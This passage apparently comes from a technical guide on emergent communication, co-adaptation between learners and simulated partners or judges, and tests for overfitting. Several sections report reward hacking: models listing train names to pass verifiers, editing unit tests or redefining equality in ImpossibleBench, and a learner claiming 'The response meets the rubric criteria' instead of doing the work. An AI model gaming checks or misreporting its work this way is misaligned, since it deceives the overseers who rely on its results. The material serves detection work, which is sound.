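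| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round? | Both properties right, training objects | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the object, so the networks had no shared code for a new object. With 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per color, style and shape, the same symbol still meant different things in different rounds and for different questions. Consistent words appeared only when the researchers cut the number of answer symbols to four and erased the answering network's memory between rounds. The percentages are rough because there were only about 13 new objects, but the differences are large.

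Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that two networks could develop a code that worked on new photographs but didn't describe what was in them. The networks, a speaker and a listener, both received the same two photographs, and the speaker sent one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. After training, the listener picked the target every time on new photographs. It also picked correctly 95% of the time when both "pictures" were random noise, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version, the two networks received different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, such as a different beaver for each network, which should have forced them to communicate about beavers. These networks still scored 87% on noise.

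The researchers also compared which images each network treated as similar. In the easier game, the speaker's and listener's similarity judgments had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with similarity in the original image features. The speaker treated a cabin and a telephone as almost identical and two avocados as very different. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the speaker's most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols therefore probably indicated how the two images compared in some low-level property, rather than what was in them.

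Testing on new objects revealed the catalogue numbers that Kottur and colleagues found. Detecting this code required inputs that contained nothing to name, because new photographs would not have revealed it.

### Is the message unclear, or the listener badly trained?

A listener can fail because the message is ambiguous or because it has not learned to read a clear message. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate the two mathematically. Let

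- *p*(*x*) be the probability that the game presents object *x*,
- *s*(*m*|*x*) be the probability that the speaker sends message *m* when it sees *x*,
- *r*(*x*|*m*) be the probability that the listener gives to *x* after reading *m*.

Both networks are trained to minimize the loss *L*, which is the average of −ln *r*(*x*|*m*) over objects and messages. The loss is 0 if the listener is always certain and right.

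For any speaker there is a best possible listener. It knows exactly how often the speaker uses each message for each object, and works backwards from the message by Bayes' rule:

*b*(*x*|*m*) = *p*(*x*)*s*(*m*|*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*′)*s*(*m*|*x*′),

where the sum runs over all objects *x*′. Since −ln *r* = −ln *b* + ln(*b*/*r*), averaging both terms gives

*L* = *H*(*X*|*M*) + average over *m* of Σ *b*(*x*|*m*) ln(*b*(*x*|*m*)/*r*(*x*|*m*)),

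where the last sum runs over all objects *x*. *X* and *M* stand for the object and the message as random quantities. *H*(*X*|*M*), the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the best listener. The other term is the co-adaptation loss. It measures how far the actual listener is from the best one, and is 0 when they agree.

Suppose there are four equally likely objects and the speaker has a different message for each. The best possible listener is always certain of the object, so the information loss is 0. If the actual listener gives the right object a probability of 0.7, the co-adaptation loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the speaker has equally clear messages for four new objects, but the listener gives the right one a probability of only 0.25, which is no better than guessing, the co-adaptation loss rises to −ln 0.25,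 or 1.39 nats. The last row of the table shows a speaker that uses one message for each pair of objects and a listener that gives each member of the right pair a probability of 0.35.

| Case | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear messages, training objects | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Clear messages, new objects | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One message per pair of objects | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.05 |

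More practice for the listener could remove the loss in the first two rows, but could never bring the last one below 0.69.

### The probe listener and early stopping

With many objects, nobody can calculate the best listener directly, so Rita and colleagues train one. They freeze the speaker and the original listener, then train a "probe" listener from scratch on the speaker's messages until it stops improving. The probe's loss is an estimate of the information loss, and the amount by which the original listener's loss exceeds it is an estimate of the co-adaptation loss. To estimate these losses on new objects, they train the probe on messages about the full range of objects, because a probe trained only on the training objects might fail for the same reason as the original listener.

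In the experiment, the speaker and listener trained on only 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six properties that could take ten values. The information loss soon fell to almost zero for both training and new objects, so the speaker's messages were clear. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the listener had overfitted to the messages it had trained on.

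This also damaged the speaker's code, because the speaker learns from what the listener understands. To prevent this, Rita and colleagues replaced the listener with an untrained one after every speaker update. They trained each replacement until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects, a common precaution called early stopping. To compare the codes, they trained fresh probe listeners on messages about the training objects and tested them on messages about new objects.

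| Treatment of the listener during training | Properties of new objects that a fresh listener recovers |
|---|---|
| Trains continuously with the speaker | 58% |
| Same, with a penalty on large weights | 72% |
| Same, also without layer normalization | 87% |
| Retrained after every update, with early stopping | 95% |

Retraining the listener for a fixed number of steps worked just as well when that number was between about 50 and 250. With fewer steps the listener learned too little, and with more it overfitted again. The two less demanding remedies in the table, which change only the listener's training, gained most of the benefit. Similar changes to the speaker helped less. In games with photographs, early stopping raised the score from 39% to 69% when the networks trained on a hundredth of a set of celebrity faces, but only from 94% to 97% when they trained on the whole set.

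The pressure to suit the listener helps a speaker's code generalize, provided that the listener has not memorized the training examples. When Rita and colleagues removed this pressure, so that the speaker only had to be unambiguous, its code generalized about 15 percentage points worse than in ordinary training.

### Replacing the listener

Retraining a listener after every update takes a lot of computation. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, replaced the listener only every 6,000 training steps, so one speaker had to teach 50 listeners in turn. They expected this to favor codes that are easy to learn. As a check, they first taught untrained listeners two artificial codes for 32 colored shapes. One had a separate letter for each color and each shape, and the other assigned the same messages to objects at random. Listeners learned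 the structured code much faster.

The measure of structure was topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly structured code scores 1. By the end of training, speakers whose listeners had been replaced averaged 0.59, and speakers that had kept one listener averaged 0.51. New listeners also learned the codes of speakers whose listeners had been replaced faster. Both groups succeeded about 97% of the time with their own listeners, so the reward did not reflect the difference in structure. The averages come from 1,000 runs, so the effect is reliable, but it is modest, and most codes remained far from perfectly structured.

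Replacing listeners gradually worked less well than replacing them all together. When a speaker addressed ten listeners at once and the researchers replaced them at staggered times, topographic similarity stayed around 0.56. It rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten together. With staggered replacement, the other nine listeners have already learned the old code whenever a new listener arrives, so the speaker loses little by keeping it.

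### Larger groups

People who play such games in larger groups tend to develop more systematic languages, apparently because nobody can remember a separate set of habits for every partner. Training networks in larger groups might therefore help too, but the experiments reviewed in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) had mixed results. Tieleman and colleagues found that larger groups developed fewer idiosyncrasies, but their networks exchanged lists of continuous numbers instead of symbols. When networks exchanged symbols, Chaabouni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger groups, and neither did Rita, Strub and colleagues in a separate study.

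Larger groups began to help when the networks differed from one another. Rita, Strub and colleagues gave each network its own learning speed, which partly restored the effect seen in people. Michel and colleagues restored it by joining a speaker and a listener into one agent and training each listener only for its own speaker. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, suggest that ordinary networks have enough memory to store every partner's habits. Adding identical partners may therefore just produce a larger group with a private code. Galke and Raviv consider periodic resets the most reliable of the methods they review for getting structured codes.

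### Conventions that survive relabeling

Partners can also fail because they make different but equally good choices, like drivers who keep to different sides of the road. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

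A network that trains with a copy of itself (self-play) settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1 every time. When it is paired with a network trained separately in the same way, it earns 1/9, or 0.11, on average, because nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other. The tenth lever gives a smaller reward, but it is the only one that two separately trained networks can both identify.

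Other-Play finds it by shuffling the labels during training. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, which are the relabelings that change nothing important. In each episode, the partner plays the learner's own policy under a randomly chosen relabeling. The learner maximizes

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the policies of the two players, *φ* is the relabeling and *J* is their expected reward. If the learner always pulls lever 3, its relabeled partner pulls any of the nine, and the average is 0.11. If it pulls the tenth, relabeling makes no difference and it earns 0.9.

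Hu and colleagues then tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players cannot see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints about color or rank. The colors are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 networks with each method and tested cross-play by pairing them with one another.

| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Cross-play score |
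|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, but the first method's networks were useless with anyone else. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it ties a network's choices to the cards instead of to its partner's habits. In a small but encouraging test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best network that had both additions and 9.15 with a leading self-play network.

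Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One network learned to treat a hint about any color as an instruction to play the fifth card. This convention works however the colors are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that networks trained with Other-Play tend to settle on hinting a card's rank to mean "play this". A partner who uses color hints for that purpose could still misunderstand these networks' hints.

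Shuffling also works only if some option stands out, as the tenth lever did. In an abstract code every symbol is interchangeable, so shuffling them all leaves no basis for agreement. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) provided one by having simulated bodies communicate through gestures that require different amounts of energy. Some of the ten meanings were much more common than others, so the sensible code uses the lowest-energy gestures for the most common meanings. The networks still communicated almost perfectly with their training partners and poorly with others. The researchers then trained outside observers on one set of gesturing networks and tested them on another. Observers that saw only the energy of each gesture understood about 34%, the same as if they had always guessed the most common meaning.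 The best training method raised this to 61%.

### Varied partners that stay frozen

An alternative to shuffling labels is to collect partners that already behave differently. The usual test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that networks trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but drastically worse when paired with a model of a human player.

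In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 networks separately by self-play, so that each developed its own habits. They saved three versions of each network: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new learner to cook with them. Because the partners could no longer change, the learner had to adapt to them and could not develop a private convention with them. The table shows average deliveries per game with partners that were new to the learner.

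| Unfamiliar partner | Learner trained with all three versions | Learner trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Networks of varied designs and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Past versions required no extra training, yet including them more than doubled the score with the human imitator. Varying the design of the networks helped only when the past versions were missing. In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play learner delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every alternative. One alternative had trained in a group of 32 networks that all learned together, so having many partners was not enough to match Fictitious Co-Play. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the partners, because the group also lacked past versions.

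A frozen collection of partners can still leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every self-play partner learns to make it. A person who dislikes onions may cook tomato soup instead, and the learner then spoils their plan. Training with different random seeds produces partners that make onion soup in different ways, but none that make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues concede that their method may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match what people want, and that complex games may need unrealistically many training partners.

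*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trains partners to have different conventions instead of relying on random seeds. In its Overcooked study, this was the only method whose learner outscored an expert human partner when playing with people. For a scripted or simulated teacher, the easiest lesson to apply is to keep old versions and mix them into later training, although these experiments tested it only in games.

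### Forgetting English

Networks that have learned a human language can lose it when they train together for reward, a process called language drift. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speakers to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. In most cases the speaker had first learned English from captions. The table gives results on difficult pairs, where random guessing would be right half the time.

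| Training of the speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward only for choosing among captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

Some of the damage was easy to see. One speaker kept repeating "camping", and another used "tree" for the ground. The damage was hardest to detect when the English stayed intact. One speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener chose correctly, so the two must have attached some extra meaning to the sentence.

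To isolate this kind of drift, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the right scene, so every caption would have passed grammar and factual checks. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the listener network succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

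A listener trained beforehand on informative human captions and then kept fixed predicted people's success much better. Using it as the teacher improved some speakers' results with people, in one case from 69% to 75%, but made one speaker's slightly worse.

Freezing one partner also limits what the pair can learn. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, studied a pair of networks in which the first translated French into English and the second translated that English into German. The German improved by 5.3 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when the first network was frozen, and by 11.3 points when both networks learned from the quality of the German alone. But when both learned, the English lost 10.2 points and filled with repeated words and invented ones such as "acacgame".

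Seeded iterated learning lets both networks learn but repeatedly filters the language:

1. Copy the current pair, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the English-writing teacher translate a set of French sentences.
4. Train the English-writing student to imitate those translations, again for a limited time.
5. Let the other student adapt to the new English, then start again.

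The idea is that a student with little time learns regular patterns before odd ones, so new quirks tend to disappear in step 4. In most rounds, a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. In a simpler game, students that imitated the teacher's full range of probabilities for too long lost this advantage.

Seeded iterated learning improved the German by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level. A simpler remedy is to keep training on the original translations alongside the task. With a moderate weight on those translations, this also stopped the drift and improved the German by only 0.9 points less. Seeded iterated learning is therefore most useful when the original data are poor or no longer available. It also has to continue throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it early and went back to ordinary training, the English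 deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving.

### Language models and judges that learn

Today's language models already share a language, so they may be able to coordinate using the meanings of words, whereas the networks in the lever game could use only payoffs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests such models on Hanabi and smaller games. One of the smaller games has two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, much like the lever game. Another has a harder version that permutes the signals.

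Co-adaptation is a greater concern when a judge, or a rubric writer as in *EvoRubrics*, trains together with the learner. How freely the pair can form a private agreement depends on what the judge is rewarded for. In a Lewis game, both sides earn reward for agreeing. A judge trained on correct labels loses reward when it agrees with a wrong answer, which should make such agreements harder to keep. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, correct answers in a tenth of the judging prompts were enough to prevent a collapse. Another option is to keep the judge fixed, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

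Nobody seems to have published a cross-play test of judges that learn, though it would be simple to run. A builder would train two learner-judge pairs from different random seeds, freeze all four models, and have each judge grade both learners' answers to the same new questions. If each learner scores much higher with its own judge, the pairs have probably co-adapted. Equal scores are less informative, because two judges that started from the same model may share errors, as fixed judges in an ensemble do.

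## Testing whether the trained learner has learned the task

Two networks that share a private code earn full reward together, so their training scores don't show whether either has learned the task. The same is true of a learner that has overfitted to a script, a simulated user or a judge. To find out, the builder has to change the conditions and see what the learner can still do.

The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Each is worth using before and after training, because a weakness the learner had from the start did not come from the teacher.

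| Change | Result that suggests the learner has fitted its teacher | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove information the task needs | It still earns the reward | The information is available elsewhere |
| Rename or reorder the task | It stops succeeding | The new names are harder to process |
| Make the task impossible | It passes | It took the tests to be what the user really wanted |
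| Replace the simulated user | It does much worse than a learner trained with the new user | The new user behaves in ways it never met |
| Replace the judge | The training score rises while the new score falls | The new judge dislikes its style |

### Removing information

If the learner's task is to follow instructions, the builder can replace each instruction with one from another task and grade the response against the original instruction. A learner that still earns the reward did not need the original instruction to earn it. Using a blank instruction works less well, since a learner may fail only because it has never seen one.

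A more thorough test is to train a second learner that never receives the information. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this in *SMACv2* with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of 14 battles in which each learner controls one unit against the game's built-in AI. Their "open-loop" policies received only the time step and their own unit's ID number. Without information about allies or enemies, they could learn only a fixed schedule of actions.

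With one training algorithm, these blind policies did as well as sighted ones in at least four battles. In others, they won often, but clearly less often than sighted ones. After trying a second algorithm on the harder battles, Ellis and colleagues found only four battles in which no blind policy learned to play well. The battles always start with the same units in the same places, and little in them is random. Their replacement, SMACv2, generates new teams and starting positions for every battle, and blind policies fail on it.

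The blind learner's score *b* gives a baseline for the real learner's score *s*. The share of the remaining reward that the real learner earns is

(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

If a tutor asks for the pear 90% of the time, a learner can score 0.9 by always choosing the pear without reading the request. Reading could add at most 0.1 to that score, so a learner that scores 0.92 has made only a fifth of the possible improvement.

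If a blind learner succeeds, the reward can be earned without the information, but a sighted learner may still be using it. To check this, Ellis and colleagues took a trained network that predicts how much reward a team's actions will bring, and tried to reproduce its predictions from the time step alone. The error was 5% to 10% of the average prediction for most of a battle and about 15% at its worst. This suggests that the network relied little on its observations, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the predicted reward may depend on how much of the battle is left, while small differences in predicted reward between actions determine which one the team takes.

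### Renaming the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and identifies the ones that go east. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual grader only checks whether the rule gives the right directions for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

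The isomorphic test grades the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but everything else, including colors and lengths, stays the same. A general rule still works on the copy, but a list of particular trains fails because the names in it no longer exist. The test also catches disguised lists, such as one GPT-5 wrote that looked like a general rule but named particular cars.

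The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, because the usual grader accepts both kinds of answer.

| Model | Real rule | List of names | Accepted by the usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
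| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The usual grader would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although the model found a real rule for only 3% of these puzzles. More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini find real rules but also made it produce more lists.

Helff and colleagues found no lists from models trained without reinforcement learning against a verifier. However, two of the three OLMo models trained this way also produced none, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and one with the isomorphic test as the grader. In the run with the usual grader, scores from the two graders rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. They stayed together in the run with the isomorphic test. The experiment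 covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

This test regrades an existing answer, so unfamiliar names can't confuse the learner. If the builder instead asks for a new answer to a renamed task, the new names could confuse it. To help separate that confusion from reliance on particular names, the builder can try several sets of names and compare the differences in results with those between repeated attempts at the original task.

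A rule can pass the isomorphic test without being general. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, for example as "a red car followed by a short blue one". Such descriptions would still hold after the renaming, and only testing the rule on new trains would show that it merely lists the original ones.

### Making the task impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the unit tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions implied an answer of 2, a test might require 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to edit the tests, so any program that passed had violated the instructions.

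When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software bugs, but only 2.9% of those based on short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs, counted how often a test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

A model that passes may have treated the tests as a better guide to what the user wanted. The effect of prompt wording gives this explanation some support. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the software bugs with contradictory tests, the option of asking for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Because the cheating rate depends on the prompt, a builder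 should use the same prompt before and after training.

The altered tests also need checking. The researchers discarded 8.8% of the software tasks with one changed value because the original solution, or leaving the code unchanged, still passed.

Results for 2026 models vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model made a total of 120 attempts across 20 impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had not endorsed a shortcut in any of 200 written dilemmas. Asking a model whether it would cheat is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. In 264 cases of cheating by three models, the model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27%.

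*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) covers eight models and 20 coding tasks. It reports that more models tended to cheat on harder tasks, and that recent Claude models no longer showed the cheating users had reported in earlier ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A builder who starts from one of these models should test that exact version.

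Cheating can also make an ordinary evaluation hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the evaluator METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

Impossible tasks don't show how often a learner cheats when an honest solution exists. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting detectable exploits in command-line tasks, so a program can check whether a model used one.

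### Replacing the simulated user

Testing a policy with a different simulated user requires a second simulator. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) used two, both simulating people looking for a restaurant. The rule-based simulator worked through a list of things to say and sent them as structured data. The neural simulator wrote sentences and had learned from about 1,600 recorded conversations. The researchers trained five policies with each simulator and tested all ten with both. The table gives average success rates.

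| Training | Tested with the neural user | Tested with the rule-based user |
|---|---|---|
| Neural user, 1,000 dialogues | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural user, 4,000 dialogues | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Rule-based user, 1,000 dialogues | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Rule-based user, 4,000 dialogues | 45.5% | 99.5% |

The safest comparisons are within a column, where every policy faces the same user. After 4,000 dialogues, policies trained with the neural user led those trained with the rule-based user by 51.1 points when tested with the neural user, but trailed them by 5.5 points when tested with the rule-based one. If the results reflected only how hard each user was and how good each set of policies was overall, the lead would be about the same in both columns. Policies trained with the neural user succeeded with it 96.6% of the time, so it was not too difficult.

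The policies may have scored only 45.5% because they had never learned to handle things that only the neural user did, rather than because they had exploited the rule-based user. For instance, a parser had to turn the neural user's sentences into structured data, and training with the rule-based user could not have prepared them for parsing mistakes. The weakness was already present after 1,000 dialogues, and further training reduced it slightly.

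The other policies show a clearer sign of overfitting, though the effect is much smaller than the 51-point gap. These policies were trained with the neural user. As training went from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, their scores rose by 1.2 points with that user and fell by 3.3 points with the rule-based user. Kreyssig and colleagues saw this decline in all five policies. The LOGIGEN ablation showed a similar decline with an unfamiliar user.

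They then had people use two policies from each group, with 250 conversations per policy. The policies trained with the neural user succeeded 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, and those trained with the rule-based user 90.0% and 88.5%. The average difference is 3.4 points, slightly less than twice its standard error of about 1.8. The policy that succeeded 90.0% of the time with people had succeeded only 71.5% of the time with the neural user. Training with the neural user had also produced better results in the test with a second simulator, but by a much larger margin than with people.

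### Cross-simulator tests in 2026

Suh, Raj and colleagues made a similar comparison with modern assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. Some simulated users were language models instructed to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. LLM judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

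| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Assistants score higher with cooperative users, so scores should be compared only within a row. The assistant trained with the simple role-playing user scored almost as high as the one trained with the fine-tuned user when both were tested with the role-playing user, but 9.8 points lower when they were tested with the second fine-tuned user, which no assistant had trained with. Long conversations are particularly useful in such a test. When Suh and colleagues tested another role-play-trained assistant with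 the fine-tuned user, it fell further behind as conversations went on.

In one study, 283 people chose between replies from two assistants while working on a piece of writing. They preferred the assistant trained with simple role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. Tests with simulated users had correctly predicted which assistant was better, but they had also shown a 12-point improvement in the role-play-trained assistant that people did not notice. Part of this improvement may be adaptation to the judges, because the same judges appear to have produced both the test scores and the training reward. The people also worked only on writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

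*MIMESIS* uses a larger set of unfamiliar users. The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, then tested both with nine other models. The agent trained with the simulator did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. This is good evidence that its training transferred better. But the comparison leaves out the two training users, so it doesn't show how much either agent's score dropped with new users, and all nine test users were models rather than people.

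The same researchers measured how much the choice of user can distort a score. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, but between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading language models playing the user. With two small models that had no special training as users, its completion rate was about 15 points lower than with people. A learner's score may therefore drop after a change of simulator only because the old one was too helpful, which is another reason to test a comparison learner with both.

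### What simulator benchmarks miss

A builder might use a benchmark to choose a realistic second simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three such benchmarks by breaking a simulator in ten ways. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and games. The faults included making the simulated user pursue a different goal or stop too early. They counted a fault as detected if at least one of a benchmark's scores reliably fell.

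The three benchmarks detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed favoritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Simulated users that approved broken work even received better combined scores on the benchmarks.

Favoritism matters when the builder is comparing learners. If the second simulator favors one learner's style, that learner will seem to transfer well. Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Their benchmark, which includes this comparison, detected all ten faults, but they had designed the faults themselves. It is not very sensitive to occasional favoritism. When a tenth of the replays for the affected agents were biased, it could barely distinguish them from unbiased ones.

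### Regrading with the same judge

A builder can give the original judge better instructions before switching to a stronger one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPD Before RL* with two learners that answered science questions. Both had first learned from a larger model that could see the grading rubric. One imitated complete answers that the larger model wrote under instructions to maximize the rubric score. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both then trained with rewards from the judge Qwen3-32B.

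The learner that had imitated complete answers began to claim success instead of doing the work. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the full derivation was present and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks and gave 0.648 to the other learner, which had written out formulas.

The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and sent the flagged answers back to the same judge, telling it not to give credit for claims alone.

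| Learner after 600 steps | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matched next-word probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The same judge graded both times, so a difference between judges can't explain the fall. But the researchers regraded only flagged answers, so the second learner's score could hardly change. The loss per flagged answer is a fairer comparison, and it was about 0.57 for the first learner and 0.3 for the second. The new instructions may also have made the judge stricter about honest answers. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would measure this and might reveal tricks the keyword search missed. In another run, for instance, a learner earned credit for outlines that lacked the required content.

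### When the gold judge may be wrong

Regrading works only for tricks that someone has already noticed. To find others, a builder needs a gold judge or a panel like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, and either can be wrong too.

A constant difference in strictness between the two judges can't explain a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises. A growing gap is stronger evidence of exploitation than the lack of a gap is evidence against it, because a learner can exploit errors that both judges share without creating a gap.

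Rewards can also rise while performance stalls or falls in experiments where the true score is certain, such as those in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted quirks and Egashira and colleagues used sums. These results make exploitation a plausible explanation for the decline in the two-judge experiments on rubric dropout, but they can't confirm it for a particular pair of judges.

A gold judge whose errors grow as the learner's style changes could still produce a false alarm. Suppose it scores long answers too low and the learner's answers get longer. The builder can compare early and late answers of similar length, and if the late ones still have a larger gap, length is not the whole explanation. The builder can also rewrite some early answers in the later style without changing their content, which should leave their gold scores unchanged. A second gold judge of a different kind, such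 as one that runs code or checks quotations against a source, can help too.

People should also check some of the disagreements, as Zhang did with the leaky unit tests. Fewer than half of the disputed programs were wrong in one model family, and 45.4% and 62.8% were wrong in two others. In two of the three families, a builder who trusted the stricter tests completely would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

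Zhang also warns against concluding that a test is faulty just because every trained learner fails it, since all the learners may have made the same mistake.

A random sample of 100 disagreements gives the share of real errors with a standard error of at most five percentage points, provided that the disagreements are independent. Drawing separate samples from early and late in training is better. If the gap between the judges grows and most late disagreements are still real errors by the learner, the proxy judge is rewarding more bad answers. If most late disagreements are instead good answers that the gold judge rejected, the gold judge is reacting to the learner's style.
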